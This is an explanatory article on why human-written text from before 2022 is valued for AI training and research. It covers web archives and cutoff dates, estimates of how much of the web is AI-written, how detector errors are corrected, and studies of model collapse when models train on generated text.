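# Human-written data from before 2022 as a scarce resource for AI

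## What is pre-2022 human-written data, and why does the date matter?

Pre-2022 human-written data is the web pages, books, news stories, forum posts, emails and other text that people wrote before AI writing tools came into mass use. Developers built the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly from this kind of text. Since late 2022, people have used those models to publish large amounts of AI-written text, meaning text that a model generated or substantially edited. Anyone who collects web pages today gets a mix of both. Some researchers, lawyers and publishers therefore argue that AI developers will need the older text and that nobody can make more of it.

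### How old text reaches a language model

Much of it comes from web snapshots, each a dated copy of many web pages made by a program called a crawler. The crawler starts from a list of addresses, downloads each page, stores the copy with the time of the download, and adds any links it finds to the list. The best-known public collection is the Wayback Machine of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. It began in 1996 and held more than 468 billion pages by September 2020, according to Cloudflare (2020), a web services company that works with the archive.

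The safest pre-2022 text is text that somebody also captured before 2022. A copy that a crawler saved in 2019 cannot contain a sentence from 2023 unless somebody has tampered with the archive. A date stamp on a live page gives no such assurance because, as Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, anyone can easily change it. Even accurate dates can mislead. Pant, in *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025), imagines a local news report from April 2019 that its publisher exports to a new file in March 2025. The export does not make it new reporting, and the 2019 date does not establish how it was written.

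To train a model on a snapshot, a developer first removes menus, duplicates and junk, then splits the remaining text into tokens, the units of text a model processes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. Short common words are usually one token each, and rare words break into several.

Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software looks up the token that the writer actually used and computes a penalty from the probability the model gave it. Averaged over N tokens, the penalty is

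L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all the tokens before it)

If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is about 0.69. If it gives a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make L slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The formula has no term for whether a text is true or well written, or whether a person wrote it. A model with a low L has learned the patterns in its training text. If earlier models generated some of that text, it has learned their patterns too, which is why it matters who wrote the training data.

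### From battleships to web pages

The usual metaphor for pre-2022 text is "low-background" steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the explosions the air carried traces of radioactive substances such as cobalt-60, some of which ended up in the metal. This makes no difference in a bridge, but in an instrument that counts very faint radiation, a contaminated casing adds counts of its own. Physicists therefore sought out steel from before the explosions, much of it from ships. Pant describes how steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana became part of a shielded room in Richland, Washington, where staff measure radioactivity inside the human body.

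Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, applied the comparison to data from before 2022 on December 5, 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later that month, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked whether AI had ended the "low background radiation" era of the internet. In March 2023, John Graham-Cumming, then Cloudflare's chief technology officer, built lowbackgroundsteel.ai to track content from before AI generation became widespread. Many people now associate the idea with Graham-Cumming, though McDonald made the comparison earlier.

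People began to doubt the metaphor soon after it appeared. Pant traces it through several publications from 2023. In June, the writer Matt Rickard worried about AI text in datasets, but also considered whether generated data might improve on human mistakes and biases. In July, *Scientific American* pointed out that old data alone would not solve the problem, because a fixed collection becomes outdated as the world changes.

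Graham-Cumming announced the site more widely in a blog post of June 10, 2025, and Ars Technica, The Register and others covered the idea that month. The post set off a long Hacker News thread, which the site's front page mirrors. One commenter took the point to be "avoiding training AI on its own output", and another took it to be linguistic research. Graham-Cumming himself said the idea was "to keep track of stuff that we know humans made". He also offered some evidence against the first reading. POPFile, an email filter he wrote in the early 2000s, worked well when it retrained on its own verdicts, as long as it used only those made with fairly high confidence. Sorting spam is much simpler than writing prose, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that the person most associated with the steel comparison was not claiming that machine output always spoils a training set.

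### Choosing a cut-off date

The most common cutoff is November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. The argument for this date is how many people used ChatGPT. It was free, needed no technical skill, and gained more than 100 million users in its first two months, as New Atlas' *ChatGPT* reported.

But people were publishing AI-written text well before ChatGPT. OpenAI opened a programming interface to its earlier model GPT-3 in June 2020, at first to selected developers, and by 2021 companies were selling marketing tools built on it. Others used free models such as GPT-Neo. *Verisimilitude*, an essay on AI and the volunteer moderators of the forum site Reddit, describes GPT-Neo bots that posted in a cryptocurrency forum in 2021 to collect karma, the points Reddit users award each other. In 2022, still before ChatGPT, a user complained that a growing number of bots in a question-and-answer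 forum were posting replies that sounded reasonable but made no sense.

A careful collector might therefore stop earlier. The maintainer of wordfreq, a widely used database of word frequencies, froze it with data through 2021. A June 2020 cutoff would exclude practically everything GPT-3 wrote, but it would also discard two and a half years of human writing, including most of what people wrote about the COVID-19 pandemic. Few people had access to these tools between 2020 and 2022, so that period probably contains little AI text, and for most purposes excluding it doesn't seem worth the loss of human writing.

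An early date does not rule out machine-made text either. Pant notes that the Associated Press was publishing automated reports on company earnings by 2015. Anyone with a website has had access to free machine translation since the 2000s, and spammers were stitching together pages for search engines long before they had language models. Burden and colleagues write that anyone who collected data before 2022 has "nearly guaranteed uncontaminated training sets". That is about right for contamination by chatbots, but too strong for machine-made text in general.

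Much of what humans wrote without AI was bad. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* calls pre-2022 content "quite precious" but concedes that it "contains a lot of crap". A developer can use a text's date to rule out certain ways it was produced, but not to judge whether it is accurate or worth reading.

Limiting a collection to a given year is error-prone even for much older texts. Constantin (2026) found this in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, which describes training a small language model, for about $80, only on texts from before 1900. Old books tend to reach the web with modern prefaces, footnotes and catalog notes attached, and someone has to find these and cut them out.

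The right cutoff date depends on how the data will be used. A linguist counting words in a corpus of billions can tolerate a few thousand bot posts from 2021. If someone must show that a person wrote a particular essay, any date after about 2019 is limited evidence, and they also need a record of who wrote it and how.

### Does text behave like steel?

The comparison with steel fails in one important respect, because steel gets used up. A plate from the USS Indiana that stands in a wall in Richland cannot also shield a detector in Italy, so every new user leaves less for the rest. People can reuse text any number of times, and a copy costs almost nothing. The supply of text from 2019 cannot grow, but reading it or training on it does not shrink it.

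Testing is a partial exception. Once a developer has trained a model on a text, that text can no longer serve as an unseen test for that model, even though every copy of it survives.

The CIA World Factbook, a reference work on the world's countries, shows how easily text can be rescued when conditions are good. After the CIA took the Factbook offline and redirected visitors to a closure notice, the programmer Simon Willison downloaded a 384-megabyte archive of the 2020 edition and put all of it back on the web. He could do this because the CIA had published yearly archives of the site up to 2020, the Internet Archive had kept them, and the Factbook was in the public domain, so he needed no permission.

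Old text becomes scarce if any of these conditions fails, and copies do get lost. A writer for GZERO Media recalls writing dozens of articles from Brazil for FT Tilt, a *Financial Times* project that the newspaper closed in 2011. The paper also scrapped the website, and a search for those articles now finds nothing. The publisher of the technology site AnandTech was expected to keep 27 years of articles online indefinitely but removed them after a little over 11 months. Sims reported in *AnandTech's 27-year archive has vanished, but someone uploaded a 74 GB backup* that the articles survive in the Wayback Machine, where they are harder to find, and in a 74-gigabyte backup uploaded by a private person.

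Owners can also close a collection without destroying it. *The New York Times* has begun to block the Internet Archive's crawler, according to the digital rights group EFF. The block does not erase copies the archive already holds, but it stops the archive from saving older articles it missed. Most writing from the past few decades is also under copyright, and a publisher with a complete archive may well have a contract that permits only preservation. When old text is scarce, the cause is usually someone's decision or neglect. As long as a copy survives, that makes the shortage easier to remedy than a shortage of prewar steel.

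People who use the steel metaphor tend to leave out that ordinary steel recovered. Most countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air after a 1963 treaty, and the fallout decayed. At its peak, testing added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to the average person's radiation dose, less than 5 percent of the natural level. By 2008 the addition was down to 0.005. New steel is now clean enough for nearly all purposes. The builders of ultra-sensitive detectors, the subject of Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* (2026), still have a use for the old kind, but they also have alternatives. Pant cites PandaX-II, a dark matter experiment whose builders reported in 2016 on newly made low-background stainless steel for a pressure vessel. *Ultra-pure nickel for structural components of low-radioactivity instruments* (2026) evaluates nickel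 grown from vapor as a candidate for the next generation of such experiments.

The background level of AI text seems unlikely to fall by itself. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years, but an essay that a chatbot wrote in 2023 will still be machine-written in 2043, and no treaty limits the production of new ones. The nearest equivalent to recovery would be a filter good enough to remove AI text from a fresh snapshot, and Burden and colleagues judge the present methods "not very effective". Contamination is also harder to define in text than in metal, where an instrument can measure radioactivity directly. Pant points out that anyone who calls writing "contaminated" still has to name the defect, such as factual errors, lost variety or help that the writer did not disclose.

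Commissioning new human-written text is more promising, because a developer can pay people to write under conditions that rule out AI help. A few institutions already vouch for new human work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, began certifying books as human-authored in January 2025, though it relies on a signed promise from the author and does not test the prose.

New human-written text is enough for anyone who only needs more human text. It cannot replace text from 2019, because people who write today have spent years reading chatbots. *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives the example of "delve", which ChatGPT used so much more than people ever had that the word's overall frequency rose. A letter by someone who picked up "delve" from a chatbot is still human-written, but it is not evidence of how people wrote before chatbots. People will keep producing new text, but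 very little of it can come from writers who have never read a chatbot's prose.

### What people claim for old text

The boldest claim about pre-2022 human-written data is that AI developers need it for training. Burden and colleagues argue that every future web crawl will contain AI-written text, which could cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety in models trained on the output of earlier ones. Developers might then have to fall back on datasets from before generative AI spread in 2022, they argue, though they say it remains uncertain how badly contamination will affect future systems.

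Their second claim, which follows from the first, is about market power. If old text is necessary and only some companies have it, those companies gain an advantage that a newcomer may be unable to buy at any price. They include private writing as well as saved web pages, since firms that ran email, messaging and spell-checking services before 2022 collected enormous amounts of human writing that no public crawler reached. Because a holder can copy text without losing it, a shortage of this kind would come from refusal to share, which courts and legislators can in principle address.

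The remaining claim concerns research, and it can hold even if the other two fail. A developer who wants a model that works may not care where the training text came from, but a researcher who studies how people write, or what a model learns from human writing alone, needs to know that the text is human. Otherwise the results describe something else. The maintainer of wordfreq stopped updating the project for this reason, doubting that anyone has reliable information about how humans have used language since 2021.

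## How much of the web is now written by AI?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained AI-written text. Before 2022 the share was close to zero. Other published figures for AI text online range from 9 to 74 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

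Visokay and colleagues used data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published snapshots of the public web since 2008 and supplies much of the text developers use for pretraining. They sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains (registered site names, such as wikipedia.org) across all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words. The 24 percent includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

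A simple random sample would have included few pages from the most heavily linked sites, because there are so few of those sites. The researchers therefore ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain, and divided the ranking into six tiers. They included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier, among them WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The lowest tier is the bottom 90 percent of domains, where they found a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. They drew random pages from each chosen domain, then weighted the results to match the real number of pages of each kind.

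### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Five million pages are too many to check by hand, so the study relies on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Some detectors learn from labeled examples of human and AI writing. Open Pangram, the main one in this study, is a small language model that the company Pangram retrained on such examples. Other detectors don't need examples. They measure how predictable a text is, using the penalty L that developers use in pretraining. Models tend to pick likely words, so a low penalty suggests that a model wrote the text. Binoculars, the study's second detector, compares that penalty with how much two language models' predictions differ on the same text. This adjusts for subjects where any wording would be hard to predict.

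Text that is predictable to a language model can still be written by a human. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system built on Binoculars that labeled a site hosting the Bible as machine-written, because models have seen the Bible so often in training.

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it flags. Specificity is the share of human-written pages that it leaves alone, so 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate. If p is the true share of AI-written pages, then

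flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 23 percent of a sample. Then p = 0.21 / 0.88, or about 24 percent. In a sample of 10,000 pages, that means about 2,390 are AI-written. The detector correctly flags about 2,150 of them, misses about 240, and wrongly flags about 150 human-written pages.

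The two kinds of error nearly cancel in this example, but often they don't. On one standard benchmark, Open Pangram caught only 72 percent of AI-written English text. At that sensitivity, the same 23 percent would imply a true share of 30 percent. False alarms matter more when AI text is rare. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 5 percent of pages, the true share is 3.4 percent at a specificity of 0.98, but only 0.6 percent at 0.955.

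To measure a detector's false-positive rate, researchers need pages that were almost certainly written by humans and that resemble the pages they want to study. Crawls from before 2022 are the obvious source, since nearly every flag on a 2019 page is a mistake. Visokay and colleagues used their 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 to test Open Pangram, after setting its threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the human text in a benchmark collection. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English pages in those crawls and 28.5 percent of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered by site, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

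Some of those flagged pages could have been written with early AI tools such as GPT-3. To check, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Other researchers also use old text as a baseline. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) tuned two detectors to flag 1 percent of Wikipedia articles from before GPT-3.5, which then flagged over 5 percent of newly created English articles. The human-written examples in He and Govindan's study came from a 2014 crawl. Pre-2022 text is therefore hard to replace for measuring AI text, although it becomes a poorer baseline each year as the web changes.

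Old crawls contain almost no AI text, so they cannot be used to measure a detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text it catches. Visokay and colleagues therefore used benchmark collections of known origin. Their statistical model estimates the share of AI text and both error rates together. In the model, the false positive rate can vary with a page's language, length, domain type and tier, and each detector's accuracy can change once after 2021.

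### Faster growth at the edge of the web

The corrected share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. By August 2026 it had reached 11.6 percent in the most central tier and 27.5 percent in the least central. The two lowest tiers hold about 70 percent of eligible pages and account for 79 percent of the increase since December 2021. Central sites differ from small ones in language, page length and domain type, but the gap between tiers hardly changed when the researchers gave every tier the same mix.

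An estimated 32.8 percent of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17.0 percent of pages with no English. The share was 29.5 percent on .com domains, 14.6 percent on .org, and about 6 percent on both .edu and .gov. The non-English estimate is the least reliable, because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of the non-English AI text in the benchmark.

The overall figure is less certain than its published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent suggests. When Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' accuracy had not changed since 2021, the estimate rose to 27.7 percent, but that model fit the data much worse. When they let specificity drift continuously in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent. Detectors may flag more pages after 2021 because more text is AI-written or because human-written pages have changed in ways that cause more false alarms. The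 researchers had no large set of recent pages known to be human-written that they could use to distinguish between these explanations.

The estimate depends mainly on one detector, Open Pangram. The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, and the statistical model treats its results as close to uninformative. The ranking of sites by their share of AI text is much more certain than the size of that share. The share rose steadily from the center of the web to its edge in all 15 versions of the model that allowed for changes in both detector accuracy and the amount of AI text.

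### Why the published figures disagree

AI's share of all web pages is easy to confuse with its share of new ones. If a site has 100 pages from before ChatGPT and adds 20, 10 of them written by AI, then AI accounts for half of its new pages but only 8 percent of all its pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured both shares for the Pew Research Center, an American research organization. They ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. To measure the share of new pages, they could use only the 10 to 15 percent of pages that carry a publication date, which Pew notes are not a random subset of the web.

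Marketing firms have produced the highest figures. The marketing agency Graphite classified 55,400 dated articles for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, Law (2025) reported on pages that the search-marketing company Ahrefs had newly found, one per domain. Visokay and colleagues also summarize two academic studies, in which Dolezal and colleagues (2026) examined new pages in the Internet Archive and Russell and colleagues (2026) examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers.

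| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
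| Law | New English pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles with detected AI use | Summer 2025 | 9% |
| He and Govindan | English sites whose prose is mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | 21% |

The 74 percent figure is so high because a page counted if the detector judged any part of it to be AI-written. Only 2.5 percent of the pages were entirely AI-written, and at most 18 percent were more than 70 percent AI-written. Ahrefs used its own detector and gave no false-positive rate. This omission matters because one wrongly flagged passage is enough to make a human-written page count as "mixed". *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) also cites a figure of up to 74 percent for newly indexed pages, but credits it to a different source and calls it a projection.

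Graphite used a stricter test, generally counting an article as AI-written only if AI wrote more than half of it. It also sampled a narrower range of pages, keeping only articles and listicles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic, and leaving out shop pages, forums and home pages. Each of its three detectors wrongly flagged under 2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT. An earlier Graphite study of 65,000 web addresses, covered in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used a single detector and gave slightly higher numbers. Axios also cites a 2022 Europol report's forecast that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, which was far too high for text on web pages.

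According to Graphite, the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages began growing faster. Both can be true. New articles raise the overall share as long as half of them are AI-written and only a quarter of existing pages are, but this doesn't explain why the rise got faster. Some of the extra growth probably came from pages outside Graphite's sample. Among pages that mix English with another language, for instance, the AI share rose 2.7 points a year before January 2025 and 9.2 points a year after.

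The gap between Pew's 10 percent and the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages is harder to explain, because both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues dropped the roughly 40 percent of captures with too little text and adjusted for AI pages that the detector misses. They calculate that without these steps Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 percent of English captures. They write that this range brackets Pew's figure, but 10 percent is below it. The detection threshold probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pre-ChatGPT pages in Pew's setup and 4.5 percent in Visokay and colleagues', which was therefore more likely to flag a page as AI-written.

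Most of these counts also depend on software from one company, Pangram. Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues all used versions of it, and Graphite averaged it with two other detectors. He and Govindan's count of whole sites is useful partly because it doesn't use Pangram. They wanted to limit false positives, which can make up a large share of the sites a detector flags when AI-written sites are rare. If 5 percent of sites are mostly AI-written, a detector that catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of human sites will be wrong about one in six of the sites it flags. So they scored 15 prose-rich pages per site with Binoculars and judged the site from the spread of scores, which cut false positives to 0.12 percent in tests. Binoculars did poorly page by page, and it probably worked for them because they pooled many pages of clean prose.

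With this method, they found that the share of mostly AI-written sites rose from 2.0 percent in late 2022 to 20.9 percent in 2026. They call this a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. Such sites also made up 13.6 percent of the sites Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025.

### What a collector will find

For anyone gathering text today, the choice of sites matters more than the average share of AI text across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text would appear on about 116 of 1,000 pages from the most central sites, about 275 of 1,000 from the least central, and 58 of 1,000 from .gov domains. A collector can still get mostly human text from a recent crawl by keeping to the more central sites, but dropping the two least central tiers would remove about 70 percent of eligible pages, including most of those from small businesses, local clubs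 and personal sites.

Developers also measure training data in tokens rather than pages, and long pages were about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text (30 percent versus 15 percent). Pages with some AI text therefore probably supply more than 24 percent of the tokens in a new crawl, although people wrote some of the text on those pages. These figures exclude social media apps, pages behind logins, and sites that block crawlers.

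By this estimate, nearly three quarters of pages had no AI text, even at the edge of the web. Those pages are hard to identify because any filter lets some AI text through and discards some human writing. If a page also appears in a snapshot from before 2022, a collector can check whether its text has changed since.

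## Does training on AI-written text make later models worse?

Training on AI-written text can make later models worse. In experiments where each new model trains only on text from the previous one, quality falls with each generation. The damage is usually small when developers keep their original text and add machine-written text to it, and text that a developer deliberately generates and checks can even help. Researchers disagree mostly about cases where a developer collects a mixture of human-written and machine-written text and can't tell which is which.

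### How a model loses what is rare

Suppose 1 percent of people use a certain dialect word, and a researcher picks 20 people at random. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. In the other 18 percent of cases, at least one person uses the word, so its share of the sample is 5 percent or more. The average share over all cases is still 1 percent. But when the sample misses the word, anyone who describes the population from that sample alone will leave it out, and new samples drawn from that description cannot bring it back, as they could if its share were only low.

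*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when every sample is drawn from the one before. Eventually, only one option remains. An option that starts at 1 percent of the sample has a 1 percent chance of being the survivor. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

A larger sample can still miss rare items. A sample of 1,000 people would almost always include a dialect word that 1 percent of people use, but 99 percent of the time it would miss a word used by only one person in 100,000. Language has many such items, including surnames, technical terms and unpopular opinions.

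Quantities such as height lose variety too. Suppose a statistician fits a bell curve to M measurements by the standard maximum-likelihood method. The fitted variance, a measure of spread, tends to come out slightly too small, because the method measures spread around the sample's own average and not the true one. On average it is (M − 1)/M of the true value, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note. If the statistician draws M new measurements from the fitted curve, refits, and keeps going, the expected variance after n generations is

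σₙ² = σ₀² × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

With M = 100, it halves in about 69 generations.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias in the variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and multiplying by many such factors usually shrinks a number. For instance, multiplying by 0.5 and then by 1.5 leaves 75% of the original.

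All of this is sampling error, which a large enough sample can make arbitrarily small. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error, which more data does not remove: a model may be too simple for its data, and the training procedure may fit the data imperfectly.

### The experiment in Nature

Most of the public worry about model collapse goes back to a paper by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta, which means they trained it further, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

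The researchers scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average penalty that training minimizes, and a perplexity of 34 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations were trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each round, the models got only slightly worse, although they also made ten passes through their data instead of five. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

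That is a real loss, but a perplexity of about 60 is still much better than the 115 the model started with. One part of the setup also exaggerates the problem. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes unusual text before retraining starts. The researchers also did not pretrain any model from scratch, because of the energy required.

Reused random numbers may have caused some of the faster collapses in later experiments. A model picks each token partly by chance, using random numbers that software generates from a starting value called a seed. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that when they gave the popular program vLLM one seed for a whole batch, every request received the same random numbers, and reusing the seed in the next generation repeated them. Phrases favored by those numbers appeared across the batch, training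 made them more likely, and the same numbers then favored them again. Within three generations, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell to between 4.5 and 38 percent in seven small models. With a separate seed for each request, it stayed at 98 percent or more. Liu and Han also found signs of the same flaw in data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse.

Shared random seeds can't explain the result in *Nature*, because that study generated its text with beam search, which makes no random draws. Separate seeds also didn't make it safe to train only on generated text. Of the eight models that Liu and Han ran this way, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations, even though their wording stayed varied.

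Standard measurements can miss the early damage. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies and then on five rounds of biographies it generated itself. In one version, the model generated these by continuing the openings of real biographies. After one round, its score on a general-knowledge exam had barely changed (42.1 to 42.0), but a measure of how unevenly it recognized men's and women's professions had risen from 13.2 to 15.8. By the fifth round, that measure had reached 19.4 and the exam score had fallen to 32.1. Perplexity improved throughout, but only because they measured it on each round's own training text, which was becoming more predictable.

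The bias eventually shrank in another version, where the model wrote new biographies after reading three examples. The gender gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5, while the exam score dropped to 24.6, about the score expected from guessing.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The main *Nature* experiment discarded the original text, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep it. They pretrained small models on TinyStories, a set of 470 million tokens of very simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. Over the generations, error on the test stories rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones.

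The second group of models also had more training data, which could have explained the difference. So the researchers ran another version in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the protection came from keeping the old text. The protection was weaker for one type of image generator, whose error rose slowly even when the data accumulated.

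This worked even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the starting text, TinyStories. Every model in the experiment therefore learned from AI-written text from the beginning.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out why accumulation helps in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. Let T be the number of data points in each generation, d the number of input variables and σ² the variance of the noise. The first model, which learns from real data, has an expected error of

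E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

When data are replaced, each refit adds a new error of the same size to all the earlier ones, so after n generations the error is n × E₁. When data accumulate, generation i makes up only 1/i of the dataset at the time it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted rule only 1/i as far, and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error:

error after n generations = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

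The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁.

| Generations | New data replace old | Only new data, but more each time | New data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Training on the full accumulated data gets more expensive with each generation, so a developer may not be able to use it all. Kazdan and colleagues, in *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), kept the training set at a fixed size and drew it at random from the accumulated data. Error rose slowly, whereas it had exploded when each generation's data replaced the last. A random sample contains less human text each time, but a developer with a web snapshot from before 2022 knows that this text is human and can include it every time.

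### Can a little synthetic data stop progress?

Even if error stays bounded, it may stop falling as datasets grow, and companies that train on ever larger datasets count on it to keep falling. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Strong Model Collapse* that adding data can stop reducing error even when only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic.

Their proof also uses linear regression, but with different assumptions. A model trains once, on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and they test it on real data only. Real data follow one rule and synthetic data follow a slightly different one. The gap between the rules stays the same however much data the developer collects, and so does the synthetic share, p. When data are plentiful, the synthetic part adds roughly

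extra error ≈ p² × D

where D is the size of the gap between the rules. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce this, and giving the synthetic part less weight doesn't remove it unless the weight approaches zero. Larger models generally suffer more, the theory predicts, until a model has about as many adjustable numbers as training examples. Beyond that point they may suffer less.

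But because the formula squares p, the floor is very low when the synthetic share is small. The extra error is one ten-thousandth of D at a 1 percent share and one hundredth of D at 10 percent. The 1 percent figure is mathematically correct, but it is a poor reason to reject a crawl with a few AI-written pages.

Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data they test on. Human writing from 2005 fits that definition if the goal is to model how people write today. Their proof concerns this mismatch, whatever its source, so it counts against training on outdated human writing as much as on chatbot output.

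The two proofs reach different conclusions because they assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each generation makes its own random errors, which partly cancel as data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that all the synthetic data share the same error, so it doesn't cancel. Real language models make both kinds of error. Sampling noise varies from one run to the next, but a chatbot's overuse of "delve" recurs across millions of documents.

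The researchers also define "collapse" differently. Dohmatob and colleagues count an error that levels off above zero as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say the developer has avoided collapse. In a 2025 review, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers and concluded that several of the best-known disaster scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions.

### How much human text is enough?

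A web crawl collects new human writing and AI text together, without labels. Turgeman and Tirer analyze this case for the bell curve. In each round, a share α of the new data comes from the latest fitted curve and the rest from the true distribution. All the data goes into one growing pool, and the statistician refits the curve without knowing which points came from earlier fitted curves.

If every batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the error eventually goes to zero. The share can even shrink over time, as long as it does so very slowly. Speed is a different matter. With N data points in the pool, the squared error in the estimated average falls in proportion to

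1/N if α is below one half

1/N^(2(1 − α)) if α is above one half

As long as AI text makes up less than half of each batch, doubling the data halves the error, just as with purely human data. At 90 percent AI text, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 percent it takes 10^15 times as much. Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar pattern when they repeatedly retrained an image generator, but its progress eventually stalled when the share of generated images was high.

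Pew and Graphite put the AI share of new English pages or articles at 35 and 50 percent, respectively. The first estimate is below this threshold and the second is at it. A bell curve is a crude stand-in for language, so the threshold for web text could be different. Still, the result is a reason to care whether AI text stays a minority of what people publish. It also implies that filtering with a perfect detector has a limited benefit if AI text is a minority, but that the benefit keeps growing with the size of the pool if AI text is a majority.

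If no new human data arrives but the statistician keeps the original sample, the squared error in the average never rises above twice its starting value. Losing half of the original sample would also double the squared error.

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) estimate that far more human data is needed. They include two distortions that don't average out: persistent training error and the temperature setting, which developers often lower to make output more predictable. To keep a model with n possible outputs close to the human distribution, on a measure that gives rare outputs more weight, they suggest a ratio of human to synthetic data that grows slightly faster than n^2.5. With 50,000 possible outputs, roughly the vocabulary of a small language model, that would be more than 500 billion human tokens for every synthetic one.

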